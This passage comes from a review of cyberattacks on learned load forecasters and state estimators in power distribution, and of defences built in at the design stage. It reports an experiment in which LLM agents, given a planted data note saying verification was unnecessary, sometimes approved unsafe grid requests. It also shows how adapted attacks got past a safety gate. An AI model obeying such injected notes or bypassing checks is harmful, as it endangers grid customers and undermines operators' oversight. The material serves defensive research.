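There is less evidence that utilities use the newest forecasting models. Shi and colleagues divide the electricity system into end devices such as smart meters, local control centres, and virtual power plants, which combine many small generators and batteries and trade their output. They assume in their threat model that the local control centre runs a pretrained forecasting model. They call such models promising and tested them on stored data, but neither shows that utilities have adopted them.

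Learned state estimation is further from proven use than learned forecasting. The learned estimators in the attack and training experiments were all tested on simulated networks. Azimian and colleagues came closer to practice by modelling a real feeder in a US city, but they did not connect their estimator to the feeder's control room. The test on a real Danish feeder used recorded voltages, but its estimator was a conventional optimisation method.

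To demonstrate deployment, a utility would have to report that its operators or controllers act on a learned state estimate. A pilot that runs beside the existing system and controls nothing would not be enough. Some utilities may have moved beyond pilots without publishing it. Public evidence shows that utilities use load forecasts daily, but it does not show the same for learned state estimators, so on that evidence attacks on these estimators concern a tool that utilities may adopt later.

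### Outages caused by commands

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine for several hours. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages.

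The attackers caused the outages by remotely issuing commands through the companies' own control systems. They did not need to falsify measurements or forecasts. Their malware helped them prepare the attack and delayed the recovery, but E-ISAC and SANS conclude that it could not have caused the outages by itself. The attackers also deprived the operators of information by disabling communication devices at substations and flooding one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages.

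All three companies switched to manual operation and restored supply within hours, but continued to run their networks with restrictions. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a very small share of the country's customers.

Another attack followed in December 2016, on the transmission network. Shi and colleagues attribute the blackout to Industroyer, malware that exploited the automated protocols used to control grid equipment. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2017) says only that the malware was "reportedly used" in the attack. In both accounts, the attackers again manipulated commands, but used software to do what people had done by hand a year earlier.

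### Lost measurements in Poland

The attack on Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025 more closely resembled an attack on a predictor. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency response teams, the attackers targeted at least 30 sites. They damaged equipment in the substations that connect the sites to the distribution grid, including the remote terminal units that report measurements and relay commands. The distribution operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely.

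Electricity generation continued, although the attackers had enough access to disrupt it. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 sites would not have made the Polish power system unstable at the time. The same loss could matter more locally, because a single feeder can depend heavily on one solar farm.

The attack removed measurements without falsifying them. Xu and Teng tested a similar case by blocking the weather inputs of a load forecaster. A model that used readings from the Polish sites would have had to work without them or substitute old or typical values. The attack also coincided with low temperatures and snowstorms, when past values are a poor estimate of current ones. For a state estimator, losing live readings would also weaken the residual test.

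The same campaign hit two combined heat and power plants. At the larger one, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software blocked malware designed to destroy data. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the smaller plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. Operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the heat supply continued.

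### False values on operators' screens

Attackers have also tampered with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and switches. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) traces one such campaign by a group that US agencies have linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Its targets included water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain, according to the summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026).

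Once connected to a controller, the group could change the controller's logic and the values shown on operators' screens. This is the clearest case of false data in this section, but the false values were meant to mislead people. If an attacker alters only the display, a forecasting model that uses the stored readings is unaffected because those readings remain correct. A value altered in the controller could reach both the display and the model.

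Much of the published detail concerns water utilities. TechRadar reports attacks in April 2026 on controllers in water and energy systems, and in July on 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The term "energy systems" is too broad to show that an electricity distributor was attacked.

### Ordinary errors of the same size

None of these attacks relied on misleading a load forecast or a state estimate. Shi and colleagues propose a defence for forecasters, so they would have had good reason to cite such a case, but the real incidents in their introduction are Industroyer and the exploitation of controllers. These are well-known cases, not the results of a systematic search of incident databases, so we cannot conclude from them that nobody has ever attacked a grid predictor. Even a thorough search could miss such attacks, because their effects resemble ordinary errors.

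Suppose a feeder's load forecast has an average error of 4% when no one is attacking it. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 5%, and the forecast is at least 5% too low on about 16% of days, or 58 days a year. An attacker who lowered the forecast by 5% on one otherwise average day would raise that count to 59.

A repeated attack would be easier to detect. After nine days, the average of nine independent errors has a standard deviation of 5%/√9, or about 1.7%, so a constant shift of 5% would stand out. But a heatwave or a holiday period can bias real forecasts for several days in a row, so their errors are not independent and the utility would need longer to recognise the shift. It might also reasonably blame an outdated model.

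An operator would notice a large attack on the forecast for a large, predictable load. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, false temperatures raised the average forecast error for Switzerland to roughly six times the standard deviation of its ordinary errors. The operator would still have to work out whether the cause was tampering, a software fault or a failed weather service.

Rooftop solar can produce errors just as large on a single feeder. Suppose customers use 8 MW, and the operator expects sunshine and predicts that their solar panels will produce 4 MW, leaving 4 MW for the substation to supply. If clouds halve the solar output, the substation has to supply 6 MW, 50% more than expected, even though customers used as much electricity as predicted. A falsified cloud forecast would cause the same error. The two cases differ only in whether the weather service really predicted sunshine,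 which an investigator can check only if the utility or the weather service kept the original forecast.

State estimates also contain errors when there is no attack. With an error of 3.3%, like the one on the Danish feeder, a voltage 2% below nominal could appear 5.3% below, just outside a permitted band of 5%. A controller would then change a transformer tap unnecessarily. Afrin and Ardakanian's simulated attack caused the same kind of mistake, so a record of unnecessary tap changes would not by itself reveal an intruder.

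### Why such an attack could go unreported

The Polish investigation shows that the record of an attack can be incomplete even when the damage is visible. The attackers reset the network gateways at the wind and solar farms, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. The public learned of the attack on the smaller heat and power plant in August 2026, more than seven months after it happened. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

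A wrong forecast leaves less to investigate than a broken controller. If ten attacks on forecasts had taken place, each independently having a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 5% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that several attacks could have succeeded without any becoming public.

Companies may also hesitate to share what they find. A US law protects them from liability when they exchange information about cyber threats with each other and with federal agencies. Geller (2026), in *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported in November that the law was due to expire in December. If it lapses, companies may share less, so a drop in reports would not necessarily mean that attacks had declined.

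The lack of reported attacks on learned forecasters and state estimators may mean that few have occurred. An intruder who can already open circuit breakers has little need to mislead a forecaster, and the attackers in Ukraine opened the breakers directly. But they wanted a visible effect. Someone who wanted to profit from electricity prices, or to raise a utility's costs over many months, would have good reason to prefer false data. Public records probably contain more of the attacks that cause outages, because outages attract investigators. For learned state estimators, a simpler explanation is that there may be few to attack. If few utilities use them, the lack of incidents is almost no evidence about their robustness.

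### What the official warnings of 2026 cover

US agencies issued several warnings about AI-assisted attacks in the second half of 2026. The most relevant to electricity is NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published in August. Attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. The agencies list energy among the six most targeted sectors, but the US definition of the energy sector includes oil and natural gas as well as electricity, so the list does not show how much of the activity concerned power grids.

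The agencies judge that the attackers were mainly exploring systems and preparing for later disruption. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory warns of possible effects on industrial processes but reports no power outage.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), concerns software in which AI agents carry out several stages of an intrusion. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert does not mention electricity or energy, and CISA does not separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. According to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks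 on federal, state agencies* (2026), a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes its statement that campaigns since at least October had targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". The only sectors named in the quoted statement are parts of government, so "critical infrastructure" should not be read as "the power grid". The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were, according to *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026). In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the tools.

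These warnings therefore provide no evidence that anyone has used AI to attack a load forecast or a state estimate. They are still relevant to most of the experiments, which assume that the attacker already has access to the data. CISA finds that the new tools use known techniques to exploit known weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations. The Hacker News reports that in several attacks Microsoft investigated, intruders gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems in under three hours. If access becomes easier, more intruders could reach a utility's forecasting data, although they would still need to know which changes would cause harm.

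## Building security in at the design stage

Before anyone trains a model, engineers make design choices that determine much of what an intruder with access to a utility's data can do. They decide where to put sensors, which outside data to buy, how the model works and what happens when it fails.

Some of these choices are hard to reverse. Moving a voltage sensor means sending a crew to the feeder and perhaps interrupting supply. Switching weather providers changes the model's inputs, so the utility has to retrain and retest the model. Changing a fallback rule may take only a few lines of software, but operators have to practise using the new rule, and it may depend on a measurement that nobody installed.

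Zhou and colleagues write that including security at the earliest stages of design can be much cheaper and more effective. Their experiment does not test this claim because it covers only one design.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering, which the US Department of Energy sponsors, is a method for building security in early. Engineers start with the physical harm they want to prevent, then use both equipment design and security software to prevent it. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright, Lampe and Rawson, 2025) uses a fictional utility's voltage control on a distribution network as a training case.

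The method has twelve principles, and the other eleven build on the first. A team starts by listing the worst events that could follow if a critical function failed, without yet asking how likely they are. For voltage control, one such event might be a state estimator reporting false overvoltages, causing the controller to keep the real voltage too low for hours.

The team then looks for controls that do not depend on the same digital data. For example, a relay that measures the voltage at the transformer could block any tap change that would push that voltage out of its band. Falsifying the state estimate would not affect the relay.

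Several other principles apply directly to forecasting and state estimation. The team traces where important data originate and who can change them, and looks for ways to check them against the physical process or past records. It removes features the system does not need, because an intruder may be able to use functions that ordinary users cannot see. It also lists the inputs the utility does not control, which for a load forecaster would include the weather forecast. It plans and practises "diminished operating modes", including one for when staff do not know whether their data are valid.

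Wright and colleagues provide questions for a team to answer but report no results from a utility that has answered them. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) also lists questions for each phase of a system's life, and is meant to complement existing security standards.

### How strong the cost evidence is

Idaho National Laboratory asked the research organisation MITRE how to measure the value of this method. Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification*, found several obstacles. Organisations rarely publish detailed losses after an attack. It is also hard to find two similar organisations, only one of which uses the method, and to get data from both.

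The usual measure of a security investment is

return = (benefit − cost) / cost.

Spending €10,000 on security to avoid an expected loss of €15,000 gives a return of 50%. Rebori-Carretero and colleagues conclude that this calculation suits a specific change to an existing system but not a programme that starts with the first concept, because nobody can estimate the benefit of protection against attacks that are still undefined.

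The nuclear industry has a more developed cost argument, but it mainly concerns physical protection. *Security by Design Business Case Development* (Nelson, Reed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that neglecting security in a reactor's design leads to a larger cost later. It also suggests that designers neglect security because the plant's owner pays that later cost, so the designer gains little by avoiding it. A related business case from Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses industry estimates and case studies to argue that modest early spending can bring substantial long-term returns.

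This is weak evidence for distribution networks. Adding a check to a load forecaster is very different from rebuilding part of a reactor site, and much easier. The mismatch of incentives may be more relevant, since a company that sells forecasting software does not pay for the sensors a utility has to add later.

Installing a security measure early is not always worthwhile, even when adding it later would cost more. Suppose an independent voltage sensor costs €2,000 during construction and €10,000 afterwards. Ignoring interest, buying it early saves money on average if the chance of needing it later is above 20%. If the need would arise in ten years and the interest rate is 5% a year, the later cost is equivalent to about €6,100 today, and the threshold rises to 33%. The threshold would be lower if an attack could do damage before the sensor was installed.

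### Why design-stage tests expire

A robustness test at the design stage covers one version of the model, one network layout and one set of attacks, all of which change. Retraining gives the model new weights and therefore new weaknesses. Crews switch customers between feeders, and customers buy heat pumps and solar panels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists the resulting loss of accuracy, called model drift, among the main risks of using AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Attackers also learn how a defence works and design attacks that get past it.

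Building security in early can do harm if it locks in the wrong defence. A utility that built its control room around one detector would find it hard to replace that detector after someone published a way to evade it.

These objections apply much more to models than to measurements. An independent meter at the substation is still useful after the model has been retrained many times, so it makes sense to choose sensors, data channels and operating limits early and to keep the model and any detector easy to replace.

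### How many meters an intruder may control

The design starts with the tolerable forecast error, because that determines how much protection the inputs need. Suppose reserves cover a forecast that is up to 5% too low, and an intruder can alter a reading by up to 20% undetected. If the forecast is the sum of equal meter readings, altering a share p of them shifts it by up to 0.2p. Reserves cover this error while 0.2p ≤ 0.05, so an intruder can compromise up to 25% of the meters before the error exceeds them.

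If the model doubles the effect of altered readings, the limit halves to 12.5%. In general,

p ≤ (R − r) / (g·D).

- R is the forecast error that the reserves can cover.
- r is the part of R that ordinary forecast error already uses up.
- g is the model's amplification, which is 1 for a plain sum.
- D is the largest alteration that goes unnoticed.

The 25% figure applies when r is zero. If the forecast is already 3% too low without an attack, only 2% remains, and the limits fall to 10% for the plain sum and 5% for the model that doubles the effect.

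The limit is also lower when customers' loads are unequal. If 30 of 100 customers take 60% of the load in equal shares, altering one of their meters by 20% changes the total by 0.4%. Altering twelve changes it by 4.8% and altering thirteen by 5.2%, so the limit is 12 meters instead of 25. The worst-case bound for linear forecasts gives the limit for any other distribution of load among customers.

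Designers can also use the formula to compare remedies. When r is zero, halving the largest unnoticed alteration raises the limit as much as doubling the reserves or halving the amplification, so a designer can choose whichever costs least.

### Inputs, independent measurements and physical limits

The designer next has to work out which inputs an intruder could alter together. A digital signature proves that a reading came from a particular meter and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the meter measured correctly, and it gives no protection if the intruder controls the meter. A signature on weather data proves only that the forecast came from the usual provider.

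Shared equipment matters as much as signatures. If all the meters report through one server that can change their readings, a single intrusion compromises all of them. With four separate servers, each handling a quarter of the load, one intrusion just meets the 25% limit. A model that doubles the effect of altered readings would need eight servers. Adding servers later means rebuilding the data system around the forecaster.

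A meter at the head of the feeder can limit the damage even when an intruder controls every customer meter, because it measures the total flow independently. Suppose the customer readings plus estimated losses normally come within 2% of this total, and the utility raises an alarm at any larger gap. An intruder could then shift the sum of the customer readings by at most 4% unnoticed, from 2% below the measured total to 2% above. That would stay within the 5% reserve if ordinary forecast error were small.

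Comparing the total of customers' meter readings with the meter at the head of the feeder protects a model that simply adds up the readings better than it protects a neural network. If the model gives customers different weights, an intruder can change its output by raising some readings and lowering others while keeping the total the same. The feeder meter also has to report through a separate channel, or the intruder can falsify both sides of the comparison.

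Physical limits on readings allow large false values. A single-phase household connection at 230 volts with a 100-ampere limit can carry 23 kW, so the utility can reject any reading well above that. But a household using 1 kW could still report 23 times as much. To limit undetected changes to something like 20%, the utility has to compare each reading with past use, the weather or similar customers, which can lead it to reject correct readings on unusual days.

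### Model, fallback and automatic action

CISA advises operators to consider whether an established method already meets their needs before they adopt a more complex AI system. The formula shows when a simpler model is the better choice. If the reserve is 5% and attackers alter readings by 20%, a model with an ordinary error of 3% and an amplification of 2 can tolerate the compromise of 5% of meters. A slightly less accurate model, with an ordinary error of 3.5% but no amplification, can tolerate 7.5%.

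The utility also needs a simple fallback predictor that does not use the suspect inputs, such as one that repeats the load the substation meter recorded at the same hour a week earlier. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to a non-AI system when outputs become unsafe or inaccurate. If the fallback forecast can be 8% too low and reserves cover 5%, the utility has to arrange more reserves to cover the other 3% before it switches. Otherwise an intruder could cause a shortage by setting off the alarm that triggers the fallback.

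CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Where people cannot approve every action, a designer can limit the number and size of automatic steps. In Afrin and Ardakanian's one-day simulation, the more damaging attack caused 74 unnecessary tap changes. A limit of six a day would have prevented at least 68 of them. Such a limit could also block a correction that customers need, so once the limit is reached, the controller should hand over to a device that measures the voltage locally.

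The last design choice is when to test again. Reasonable triggers include retraining, a changed network layout, a new sensor or data supplier, a newly published attack, and an ordinary forecast error above its design limit. CISA describes a sequence that starts with quick tests on separate equipment, moves to more realistic tests with hardware in the loop, and only then reaches the live system. The utility can apply the same test protocol each time only if its vendor contract gives it access to the model, so it has to secure this right before it buys.

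### Building tests into training

Regular retesting is easier if it is part of training. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier et al., 2022) proposes a framework for trustworthy machine learning in power systems with five stages: creating the data, preparing them, training the model, assessing it, and embedding it in the decision it supports. Feedback loops connect the stages, so weaknesses found in a partly trained model determine which samples to add before training continues.

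The test used a simulated offshore wind hub in the North Sea, with no distribution network and no attacker. A neural network used four control settings to predict the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations fade, after the loss of any one turbine. The operator requires a ratio of at least 3%, and only 0.72% of operating points in the test data lay within a quarter of a percentage point of this limit. Evenly spread training samples therefore contain very little information about the cases where a small error changes whether an operating point meets the requirement.

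In one feedback loop, Stiasny and colleagues paused training and used the unfinished network to find inputs it predicted were near the limit. They ran the physical simulation for 200 of these, added the results to the training data and resumed training. This improved accuracy near the limit, and ordinary sampling would have needed significantly more samples to achieve the same improvement.

Another test measured how far the settings could move from a starting point before the network's prediction crossed the limit. Stiasny and colleagues estimated this distance from random samples and compared it with the exact answer from formal verification. In one series of samples, the estimate improved abruptly at about the 1,100th sample and then stayed the same up to the millionth. Another series took hundreds of thousands of samples to reach the same level. Here too, random sampling can miss the worst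 case and so overestimate the safe distance.

The framework assumes that developers can calculate the correct answer for any new input. This suits a learned state estimator, since the power-flow equations give the readings and voltages for any set of loads. After every retraining or change of layout, a utility could add altered readings that the latest version handles badly. Load forecasting is harder, because nobody can look up what demand would have been on a past day in different weather.

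### Safety gates that check independent evidence

Independent measurements become more important when software can act on the grid. Researchers have connected AI agents built on large language models to power-system software. A common safeguard is a gate, a program that checks each proposed action with the power-flow equations before it is carried out. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, notes that the gate often uses the same state estimate as the agent. If false data corrupt that estimate, the agent and the gate will both be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that the action is safe.

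Xia's November 2026 experiment used a simulated 123-bus distribution feeder with 26 solar systems. Each of 1,654 requests asked the operator to let some of these systems export more power, which raises the voltage. A request was safe if it kept all voltages at or below 1.05 times nominal. The attacker knew the operator's model and measurements and could falsify everything the solar systems reported, but could not alter substation instruments or smart meters.

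The solar readings strongly affect the estimate because there are few other measurements to check them against. A 1 kW change in a typical real-power reading changes that reading's residual by only 0.01 kW. Under the attack, a gate that used the state estimate and the residual test approved 95% of unsafe requests.

Xia's gate adds a check at four smart meters where the request is expected to raise the voltage most:

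yⱼ + Δvⱼ ≤ 1.05.

Here yⱼ is the voltage at meter j and Δvⱼ is the predicted rise. Suppose the false estimate puts the voltage at 1.030 and the predicted rise is 0.015. The result, 1.045, looks safe. But if the smart meter reads 1.040, the result is 1.055 and the gate rejects the request. If the request passes the meter check, the gate can also carry out a quarter or half of it and check whether the voltages respond as predicted.

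With both checks, the gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. Without an attack, it rejected 22% of safe ones, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. All the safe requests were within 1% of the voltage limit, where a small meter error can change the decision.

Simpler remedies did worse. Lowering the permitted voltage by 1% still let 22% of unsafe requests through and blocked every safe one. Reading the solar systems' voltages a second time hardly helped, because the attacker falsified those readings too. Feeding the four smart-meter readings into the state estimator also gave less protection than the direct check. When Xia set both methods to reject similar shares of safe requests, the estimator let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. The estimator weighs the correct readings against the false ones, and at the metered points it typically removed only 16%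 of the false shift.

The gate's error rates depend heavily on the number and accuracy of the meters, which a utility mostly decides when it buys them. With one meter per request, the gate approved 19% of unsafe requests. With sixteen, it approved only 0.2% but rejected 37% of safe requests. In a version without the trial step, reducing each meter's fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut the share of safe requests rejected from 36% to 9%.

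The first version of the gate is an example of a design-stage result that later stopped holding. It calculated the voltage rise from the output that the solar systems reported, so an attacker could make the remaining rise look small by reporting that they were already close to full output. Attacks adapted to this weakness got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then changed the calculation to start from the export limits that the operator had set.

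Attacks adapted to the revised gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator with the same meters. The 20% figure is a better guide to the gate's security than 3.1%, and a more thorough search for attacks might raise it further. Errors in the utility's records also weaken the gate. When the records assigned a solar system to the wrong phase, the power-flow check and the choice of meters both relied on wrong data, and the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests.

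Xia also tested three Claude models as agents. Without a gate, they checked the smart meters in 89 to 100% of episodes, and the false data alone led to no violations. When a note in the data stated that verification was unnecessary, one model approved two of 29 unsafe requests and another approved one. A gate outside the agents blocked all three approvals. In a separate test, two of the models could call the gate as a tool and did so in 93 to 100% of episodes. Requiring them to call it did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly accepted.

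The study covers one feeder and one family of AI models, and it does not cover changes over time. To use such a gate, a utility would need smart meters it can read on demand through a channel separate from the solar systems. These readings take minutes, so the gate suits decisions about export limits better than fast voltage control.

### Official guidance and law

CISA published its principles on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under these voluntary principles, operators should include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, and compare a system's false alarms with the rate of real events. They should also send data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into that network.

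CISA is stricter about language models, writing that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also notes that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing. The principles don't specify a tolerable prediction error or a limit on altered inputs, so each utility has to choose its own.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary as well and places no duties on electricity companies.

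The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. The Act also requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

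A safety component is one that directly protects infrastructure, people or property. A learned model that blocks dangerous switching might meet this definition, but a load forecast used only to buy electricity probably would not. The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and this exclusion could cover some detectors of false data.

Under the Act as originally adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so when they bind a utility depends on that amendment.

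| Text | Status | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Voluntary advice | Names adversarial inputs and data poisoning |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary terminology and guidance | Defines evasion and poisoning attacks |
| Wright and colleagues | Voluntary training material | Covers altered data in general, but not attacks on learned models |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems, from the applicable date | Names data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors |
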